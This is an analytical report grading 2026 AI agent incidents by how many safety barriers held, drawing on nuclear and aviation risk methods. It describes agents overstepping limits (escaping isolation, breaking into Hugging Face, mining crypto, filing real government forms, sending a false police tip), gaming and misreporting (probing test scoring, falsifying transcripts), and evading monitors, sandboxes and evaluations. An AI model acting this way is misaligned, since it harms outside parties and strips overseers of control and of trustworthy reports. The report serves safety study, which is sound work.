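In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can build a working attack on a flawed program. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated environments with few outside links, one of which was a server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the programs that process uploaded datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

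Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and the researchers concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

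OpenAI's first statement left it unclear who had caught the agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, but also that OpenAI's security team had discovered it internally. The dates in the later technical report show that Hugging Face caught the agents first. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's investigation began with an alarm on 19 July about different agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* gives a similar account from Reuters, whose sources said that OpenAI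 did not know what had happened until after the attack was over.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the route the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

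| Barrier | Marking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | failed | Hundreds of agents joined the attack, and some of the models' training had rewarded similar shortcuts |
| Access limits | failed | Agents obtained and used other people's login details |
| Isolation | failed | OpenAI repaired it on 5 and 6 July, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July |
| Monitoring | failed | OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was going on |
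| Human review | failed | Staff had seen earlier signs and let the tests continue |
| Shutdown | not tried | OpenAI first used it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended |
| Outside defenders | held when tried, but late | Hugging Face shut the agents out after they had reached production systems |

OpenAI has since measured the effect of some of the safeguards it had left off. When the models received the instructions given to customers' versions, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results don't improve the grade, because the safeguards were absent during the test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is weaker evidence than an ordinary test,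 because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what these agents had done.

Hugging Face's response ended the attack, though luck may have helped. Large groups of agents that had started at different times all stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. If the agents had reached a time or budget limit, their stopping was luck. Other agents continued into 13 July, when one altered a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, so the 12 July stoppage did not end the attack.

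The grade against the end state is **minimal**. In OpenAI's account, the agents directed the attack from OpenAI's computers, so ending their runs would have cut them off, but nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to end them. Hugging Face's defences were therefore the only barrier still working, and without them the grade would be "not effective". Intruders did get into Hugging Face's systems and take private data, so for Hugging Face the event was not a near-miss.

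Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. This is limited reassurance, because over that many independent attempts, even defences that stop all but one in 10,000 would probably fail at least once. Hugging Face also could not use commercial AI models to analyse its attack logs, because their safety filters blocked the requests, so it had to run a downloadable model on its own computers.

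The credit Hugging Face receives could change depending on what caused the mass stop on 12 July and when the company first noticed the agents, which were inside its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the signal in this case took longer. A grader should also find out who closed the source code change that the agent proposed on 13 July, which never went into use. If a reviewer at Hugging Face rejected it, a barrier against sending altered software to users held. If the agent withdrew it, the event did not test that barrier.

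The logs may also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, where agents had tried to hide how they got their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. If one had, both the monitors and the later investigation would have relied on falsified logs. The researchers also used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the researchers say it removed almost nothing important to their conclusions.

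### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had seen the same behaviour for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server to leave messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

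The 27 June alarm came in time and reached the right kind of person, but it counts as a failure under the rule for referrals because nobody stopped the agents. The margin that day was minimal. A record of what the responders knew about the administrator access could change the verdict on them, but it would not change the margin.

The agents' control of the server was discovered about nine days after it began, because their heavy traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. An alert followed the next day, and staff restoring the server found an administrator account that no person had created. Nobody had planned for a crash to expose intruders, so the discovery was lucky unless the alert would have sounded without the crash.

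OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' access and closed the weakness they had used. On 6 July the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach the outside. The test resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet about 35 hours after the blocked attempts. By the formula in the previous section, three blocked attempts are consistent with a barrier that fails up to 63 per cent of the time, so they were a poor reason to restart the test.

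OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board or understand why it mattered, although other employees had seen it in May and June. Warnings about turbulence behind the Boeing 757 similarly failed to get through to the people responsible for acting on them.

### Two events inside OpenAI

On 19 July, agents in further tests gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research computing. They opened connections that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The same day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity. Early on 20 July, staff ended six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages. They also stopped the tests and began to rebuild the compromised systems.

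In this event, monitoring and the human response both worked. Training, access limits and isolation had already failed, and the shutdown depended on the alarm, so only one independent barrier remained. The grade is a safeguard success with a minimal margin.

Much depends on how soon the alarm followed the agents' first forbidden step and whether any outsider used the exposed connections. The circumstances also favoured OpenAI. The alarm of 27 June had led to no action, but by 19 July the staff had known for two days about an unexplained attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. If Hugging Face's announcement made them take the new alarm more seriously, a similar alarm in a quieter week might not get the same response.

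OpenAI found no damage from the other event. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's package store with one of their own so that a machine used in the test would run it. Any such machine that started or restarted afterwards could have loaded and run the file automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that one did. On those facts the event was a lucky escape and the grade is "not effective", although the end state would have been milder here, with the agents' code running on one more of OpenAI's own test machines. The grade would be higher if a check would have rejected the file before it ran.

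### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so the details of individual cases come from officials and the press.

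*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department after their practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. All were incomplete and none was processed, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2026).

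Training failed, because the agents sent forms to a real government office although their task was an exercise. Isolation was absent, since nothing prevented them from reaching the live site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of the company's recent tests found no case of a model breaking through its isolation software, though models had exploited mistakes in how people set it up. The agents in this incident did not need to break through such software, because they could already open the public website. Monitoring also failed, because either nobody noticed the application in May, or somebody did and the cause remained until August.

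No barrier stopped the agents from submitting the forms, and Anthropic's shutdown controls played no part. The State Department's procedure prevented harm, because officials do not issue a visa on an incomplete form and most applicants must also attend an interview. The grade is "effective" because several good barriers remained, but all of them belonged to the State Department. Anthropic's barriers alone would be graded "not effective".

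The two accounts of the applications differ. EconoTimes reports that none had been processed when they were discovered, so they may only have been waiting in a queue. If an official or a program had already set them aside as incomplete, the department's first check worked. Otherwise, the event did not test that check. The twenty forms count as little more than one trial, because the same failure of the practice environments apparently produced all of them.

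The grade would fall if any form carried a real person's details, since a false application could complicate that person's real application later. Whether the agents mistook the live site for another practice site would matter less. A mistake would make their conduct look better, but the State Department would have received the same forms. A mistaken belief may also explain less than one would expect. In a September assessment of more serious incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the target was real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked it.

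### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model had seen nobody, and it left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam.

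As with the visa forms, training failed and nothing kept the agent off the live site. Monitoring failed because Anthropic took about two months to find the tip, and a detective could have acted on it at any time before then. Nobody had time to use a shutdown control, because sending a short message takes seconds. The only barrier that held was the spam marking, which the police provided.

If the marking had failed, a detective would have read the tip and probably looked for other evidence before questioning anyone, but that check was not tested. The grade is **limited**, and "not effective" for Anthropic's own barriers. The safety margin is smaller than for the visa forms because a detective can act on a tip without the sender appearing in person.

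The grade could go up or down depending on why the tip was marked as spam. If a detective read it and judged it worthless, then someone whose job is to screen tips stopped it, and would probably stop the next one. If a filter rejected it because the contact fields were blank, the result depended on the agent happening not to fill them in. Another agent might invent a name and telephone number, and then the tip would reach a detective. Anyone with the police's permission can easily test whether blank fields cause the rejection by submitting sample tips that differ only in those fields.

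### The mining agent in Alibaba's training runs

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent that writes software. During training, without being told to, the agent tried to use the team's computers to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to an outside server that got around the internal firewall controls, according to Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*. The team published its paper in December 2025, so the event predates 2026, but it became widely known the following March through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

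The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations coming from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining and attempts to explore the internal network. The researchers took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside intruder. Similar violations then appeared in several more training runs, and an investigation showed that the agent was causing them.

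Training and isolation failed. The firewall's alarm worked, since a rule against suspicious traffic applies whether a person or a program sends it, but nobody stopped the agent after the first alarms. Alibaba's researchers saw the danger but looked for the wrong culprit, whereas responders at OpenAI on 27 June knew that agents were responsible and judged it safe to continue. The Alibaba researchers' investigation, which eventually identified the agent, is the barrier that deserves credit.

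The violations came from the team's own training servers, so the team could still switch the agent off. The headline about an agent that freed itself therefore overstates what happened. But a connection to the outside was already open, and the only remaining safeguards were the alarm and the researchers' response. The grade is **minimal**.

The grade would depend partly on whether the firewall blocked the suspicious traffic or only recorded it. If it blocked the mining traffic every time, a barrier held repeatedly and the margin of safety was wider. The grade would also depend on the time from the first alarm to the correct diagnosis, and on any record of what the agent did over the outside connection. If the agent had copied files to the other server, the grade would be worse.

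### The agents on Epoch AI's website

The last case comes from the victim, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It reported three events in October 2026 that involved agents from Trajectory Labs, a company running an alignment evaluation. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

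The agents' training failed, and their operator's barriers did not keep them away from Epoch AI's website. Epoch AI's own defences are the only other barrier known to have been in place against an intrusion. Those defences may have blocked every attempt, but the agents may instead have given up early or lacked the skill to get in, and neither would count as a barrier. The grade is **limited** if the site's records show blocked attempts, and otherwise minimal.

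Stopping an impersonation attempt depends more on people than on software. If someone received a message falsely claiming to be from staff and checked it before acting, a human barrier held, but if nobody answered, that barrier went untested. The operator's records would also help grade the events by showing whether Trajectory Labs noticed the first one before the other two happened.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar case, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. OpenAI's test partly shared these conditions. They remove several barriers at once, so a developer that counts those barriers as separate protections will overestimate its safety margin.

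### Harm and margin rank the events differently

The table lists the events by actual harm, starting with the worst. The visa forms, the probes and the tip all did little harm, so their order is a matter of opinion.

| Event | Actual harm | Margin, counting every barrier | Margin, counting only the operator's barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Intruders in production systems, private data and code taken | minimal | not effective |
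| Agents in OpenAI's systems, 19 July | Part of the research computing needed rebuilding | minimal | minimal |
| ROME's mining | Some misuse of the team's computers | minimal | minimal |
| Visa forms | Twenty false forms on a government system | effective | not effective |
| Probes of Epoch AI's site | Impersonation of staff, no private data lost | limited at best | unknown |
| False police tip | One false message, marked as spam | limited | not effective |
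| Replaced file at OpenAI | None found | not effective | not effective |

A ranking by margin, thinnest first, would begin with the replaced file, which did no known harm, followed by the break-in at Hugging Face, ROME, the agents of 19 July, the police tip, the probes and the visa forms. ROME and the agents of 19 July swap places compared with the ranking by harm. OpenAI lost more, but its staff acted on the alarm within hours, while ROME's team needed several training runs to understand theirs. The police tip also moves ahead of the visa forms, although there were 20 forms and only one tip.

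An event's priority for investigators depends on how severe its possible end state was, as well as on how thin the margin was. The replaced file could have led to agents running code on another of OpenAI's test machines. The break-in at Hugging Face could have led to something much worse, so it deserves more of an investigator's time even though its margin was slightly wider.

By the measure in the last column, the two Anthropic cases belong with the break-in at Hugging Face, because no barrier of Anthropic's kept the forms or the tip from reaching a government office. The outcomes were mild partly because a visa office and a police tip line already expect false submissions. The same behaviour might have done more harm on the website of a small charity or a doctor's surgery where nobody checks submissions. OpenAI's own barriers did stop the agents of 19 July, though those agents did more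 damage than the forms and the tip together.

Anthropic compares incidents by a different standard. It considers the behaviour in its October cases much less severe, in terms of alignment and security, than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September. Its September assessment rated even those as limited, on the grounds that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had never worked together and had not tried to hide evidence. These are sensible criteria for judging a model's conduct, and the Hugging Face agents did worse on all three, but the criteria do not measure how close an event came to harm. A single agent that hides nothing and keeps to its exercise can still send the police a false lead, and whether a detective acts on it depends on the barriers at the police department.

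## What the methods assume and AI may not supply

Nuclear and aviation graders rely on agreement about what counts as an accident, long records of how often equipment fails, and machines that behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. AI has little of this. Some of these gaps matter less for grading a single event than for forecasting accidents.

### No accident as definite as core damage

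Engineers can establish whether a reactor core has melted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, argues that nuclear methods have limited use for the most capable AI systems partly because nuclear failures are this clearly defined. In nuclear power and aerospace, analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings. A catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT has a large number of entries, many of them overlapping.

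A grader, however, needs an end state only for the event at hand. The European aviation scheme lists ten types of accident, and graders pick one for each event. Core damage, the nuclear end state, is itself a choice, and it leaves out accidents in the pools of used fuel. For AI, engineers with good logs could give a yes-or-no answer on whether an agent is running on computers that its operator does not control and cannot switch off.

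The objection is still partly right. Scores against different end states have no common unit, so nobody can add a false police tip to a break-in the way the NRC adds up its precursors. Some harms also build up gradually instead of happening at one moment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and a model could do it slightly across many research tasks without any single task looking like a near-miss. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar build-up in everyday products, where an agent stores a misleading note in its memory and treats it as fact weeks later. Grading by barriers suits abrupt events such as escapes, but developers have to look for gradual harms in other ways.

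### Failure rates without machine-years

The first precursor study drew on 432 reactor-years of operation and still had little data on some equipment. AI developers have no comparable record. Analysts who lack data ask experts, but even engineers who knew the reactors well disagreed, choosing weights up to a hundred times apart for the same failures. For AI catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues report that people dispute both the scenarios and their key numbers. They add that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, in which events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

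Testing can fill part of this gap, because a developer can stage 300 different attempts to get past a monitor much faster than a plant can start a diesel generator 300 times. If the monitor catches all 300, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. A conditional score needs only figures of this kind, because it assumes that the agent misbehaves.

A degraded condition is harder to score. If a monitor was switched off for a week and no agent did anything wrong, a nuclear analyst would multiply by the frequency of the initiating event, which for AI is how often agents try to overstep their limits. Published figures for this vary widely between models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Claude Mythos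 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

If ten agents worked during the unmonitored week, the lowest of these rates gives a 27 per cent chance that at least one overstepped, and the highest gives more than 99 per cent. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary work, because the tests gave the models an easy way to overstep. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

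A developer could estimate the rate for its own agents by counting every attempt in its logs, including the ones that barriers blocked. Without that count, a grader can report how long the monitor was off and how many agents ran in that time, but should not estimate a probability from those figures.

### What the numerical models have produced

Researchers have tried to build the missing risk models. One framework, PRA for AI, described by Jackson and colleagues, adapts probabilistic risk assessment. Assessors look for hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then use standard descriptions of risk levels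 to place each risk in a band, record their assumptions and uncertainties, and collect the results in a report card.

The framework therefore produces bands and a list of assumptions, where a nuclear analysis would produce a figure such as 4 × 10⁻⁶. Assessors who disagree can at least identify which assumption they disagree on. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but their assessment is not independent because they include Anna Katariina Wisakanto, the framework's lead author.

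They also compare two proposals for making risk assessment more quantitative. One estimates risk from scenarios, which map the steps from a hazard to a harm so that analysts can assign a likelihood and a severity to each path. The other uses a Bayesian network to set limits on acceptable risk. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can therefore represent a cyberattack whose later stages succeed only if the earlier ones do, and it avoids multiplying failure rates as if they were independent. Analysts can also update it with evidence from tests or incidents.

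The drawback of this approach is the number of estimates it needs. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and an event that depends on ten needs 1,024. In nuclear power, many of these probabilities come from equipment records. For AI, experts would have to supply most of them, which brings back the problem of expert disagreement.

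Jackson and colleagues list open questions about how to structure these models, how much to cover, how to combine evidence, how to check the results and who should maintain them, and say they resolve none of them. They do not estimate any risk. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but specialists do not agree on what those methods are. If an incident report gives an exact probability of an AI catastrophe, the grader should ask for the model behind it and expect much of the answer to be somebody's judgement.

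### Records that go out of date

A reactor may keep the same emergency generators for decades, so last year's test results still describe them. AI models do not last that long. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), which describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and another for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Within ten weeks of the first release, a monitor that the company tested in August had three new models to cover.

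AISI has measured how much a new model can change a barrier's record. Its researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

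A grader should use the 45 per cent, since a conditional score assumes that the agent tries to escape. If a company had tested a similar sandbox and monitor against the earlier models and recorded a joint failure rate of 15 per cent, its record would understate the danger from the new model by a factor of three, even though neither barrier had changed. The test was severe, because AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

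Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI study behind these figures, that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, many monitors read the text in which a model plans its actions, which works best if the model cannot do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested managed only six-minute problems.

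Developers can respond by repeating the tests with every new model and recording the model's name and the date beside each failure rate. Some barriers will need this less than others, because a machine with no network connection keeps an agent off the internet about as well however capable the agent is. A monitor that has to understand what the agent is doing can become less reliable as agents become more capable. An old failure rate can also be too high, as it would be if a developer still used Mythos 5's 39 per cent for a model that oversteps in 3 per cent of the same scenarios.

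Retesting does not cover changes between releases, when people give an agent new tools or its memory fills with notes from earlier work. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want safety tests that follow a system over long periods of realistic use. Retesting also never builds up a long record, because the count of attempts starts again with each new model. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a barrier fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 different attempts without a failure. Developers can realistically show failure rates such as one in ten or one in 100 for AI barriers. Meeting the NRC's thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in a million would take many barriers that fail independently, which AI safeguards often do not.

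### Agents that suspect a test

An AI agent, unlike a pump, can sometimes tell a test from an emergency. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Earlier models voiced such suspicion less often. According to the online post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, and the models before it in 1 to 3 per cent.

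Anthropic has tried to measure how far models act on a suspicion that they are being tested, as distinct from merely having one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested influenced what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Scores were that high in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

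These percentages matter because they limit what a low rate of misbehaviour can prove. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves at a rate *b* when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, then

observed rate = (1 − *s*) × *b*

Mythos 5.2's observed rate in the weakened sandbox was 3.1 per cent. If *s* were 43 per cent, *b* would be 5.4 per cent, and if *s* were 96 per cent, *b* would be 78 per cent. The 78 per cent is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use, because the observed rate and the two values of *s* come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may well decide that it is not. The calculation shows only that the sandbox result cannot be interpreted without knowing how suspicion of a test affects the model's behaviour.

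Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) against real, uninvolved people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If a model misbehaves because it believes nothing is real, tests will overstate how badly it behaves elsewhere. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

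On their advice, a grader would count bad conduct in a test against a model but give good conduct less weight than it seems to deserve. UK AISI was similarly cautious about its own encouraging finding that two of Anthropic's earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about the evaluation.

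According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests. A grader needs to know which explanation is right to decide how much credit to give the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often test awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how it affects behaviour.

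One proposed remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That result, from April, would have to be repeated for each later model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals. They could then look for unstated suspicion that it is being tested, or adjust its internal signals during a test and see whether its behavior changes.

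The most useful remedy for a grader is to test the barrier instead of the agent's good intentions. When AISI had models try to escape, it was measuring the sandbox and the monitor, so it mattered less whether a model believed the exercise was real. That belief still mattered somewhat, because a model can refuse or perform below its ability. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching, so a monitor that reads reasoning may do worse against agents that know about it than it did in tests where they didn't.

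Evaluation awareness therefore does the most damage to estimates of how well the training barrier works. In most of the 2026 incidents, training had already failed, so the grade gave it no credit and is unaffected. If an event's grade depends on a model's clean behaviour in ordinary tests, the grader should mark that barrier "unknown" and score the event with and without it. Rates from staged attacks on monitors and sandboxes are more reliable, provided the agents really tried to get past them.

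### Causes that a chain of barriers misses

Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, has helped to develop an alternative for accidents in which every part may work as designed. It is called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program that should keep a process within safe limits gives the wrong command, gives it too late or gives none. Analysts work through four steps:

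1. They list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Teams, individuals, programs and AI agents can all be controllers.
3. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
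4. They work out why a controller might do any of these things.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried this on a scenario from an earlier paper on AI safety. An AI company uses an agent it does not fully trust to run research experiments, and the agent might send secret code to outsiders. A weaker but trusted model, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor all check its work. Mylius listed six losses and had 18 hazards to start from, then followed one loss and one hazard through the analysis. Almost every command turned out to have several unsafe forms, and Mylius chose four for closer study:

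- The safety team delays shutting the agent down after an attempted theft.
- A command to reset the agent's memory does not work, so information survives that should have gone.
- The auditor reports that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy.
- The agent uses ordinary file storage to keep notes that outlast a memory reset.

Two of these resemble what happened at OpenAI less than a year later. After the alarm of 27 June, responders let the test continue, and agents left messages on the package server. The match is not exact, because OpenAI's agents were writing to one another rather than to their later selves. Anyone who searches a long list in hindsight will also find some resemblances. Still, an analyst using a barrier checklist would have recorded the package server under "isolation" and checked whether the isolation held, whereas STPA would have required asking what the agents could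 write to and who could read it.

It also better explains why staff did not act. In STPA's terms, the leaders who could give the stop command lacked the feedback they needed because they had not heard of the message board. A barrier table marks human review as "failed" but has no place to record why.

Mylius concludes that the method can find causes that unstructured brainstorming may miss, and that AI could do much of the work. The demonstration used an imagined system, so it cannot show that a real developer would have prevented anything. Mylius also cites a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of its services. Fixing those defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This evidence is more persuasive, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns keeping a service running rather than preventing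 a catastrophe.

STPA produces no probability or ranking, so it cannot replace the grade. It would not show whether the alarm of 27 June was a closer call than the one of 19 July. It is most useful before an incident, when a developer is listing its barriers, and after the grading, when investigators want to know why several barriers failed together. Slow changes in how people work remain hard to capture in any score. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that each satisfactory use of an AI system can raise people's reliance on it faster than the evidence justifies, much as routine success raised reliance on visual separation near Reagan airport.

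### Ranks, bands and published assumptions

A middle position would be to rank events or sort them into broad bands instead of assigning precise probabilities, publish the assumptions behind each grade, and compare events only with similar ones.

The nuclear record supports ranking events, since reviewers of the first precursor study trusted its order of events more than its accident rate. Some errors that distort a rate also leave the order unchanged. If every monitor fails three times as often as its tests suggested, the scores of all events stopped by a monitor are off by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Low-ranked events still need reading, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse showed.

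Each band should cover at least a roughly tenfold range, such as 0.01 to 0.1. AISI's sandbox figures suggest that a new model can change a failure rate by a factor of three or more, and a tenfold band is about the narrowest in which an event near the middle would keep its grade if the true figure were three times higher or lower. With narrower bands, grades would mostly reflect which model the developer tested last. An event near the edge of a band could still change grade, and the grader should say which assumption would move it to another band.

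Anthropic already uses verbal bands for its models' overall risk. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because, according to the system card for Mythos 5.1, recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. Near-misses therefore moved the band, but it is less clear what would move it again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's November system card, calls such category judgements "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but wants Anthropic to state what test result would have crossed its next threshold for biological weapons. The same request applies to incident grades, because nobody can show that a developer was wrong to call an event "limited" if it didn't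 say beforehand what "minimal" would look like.

Outsiders can find weak points in an argument when its assumptions are published. In its August report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an assessment of the models' conduct. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness, and a model that behaves well when its inputs look like a test could make both the assessment and the experience with earlier models misleading. Anthropic lists test awareness among the report's limitations.

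*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses that section's argument from the document alone. Reviewers who have only the published document can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is right.

The rule about similar events needs a definition of "similar", since Nisula objected that nobody had defined the word for older aviation matrices. For AI, similar events could be those with the same end state, the same setting (a test or customer use), the same active safeguards and models of about the same ability. By that standard, the incidents of 2026 belong in at least two lists, one for agents that broke out or attacked systems and one for agents that sent false information to public offices. The break-in at Hugging Face and the events of 19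 July can fairly be compared because they involved the same developer's agents in the same month. ROME, which a different company trained the year before, is a looser match.

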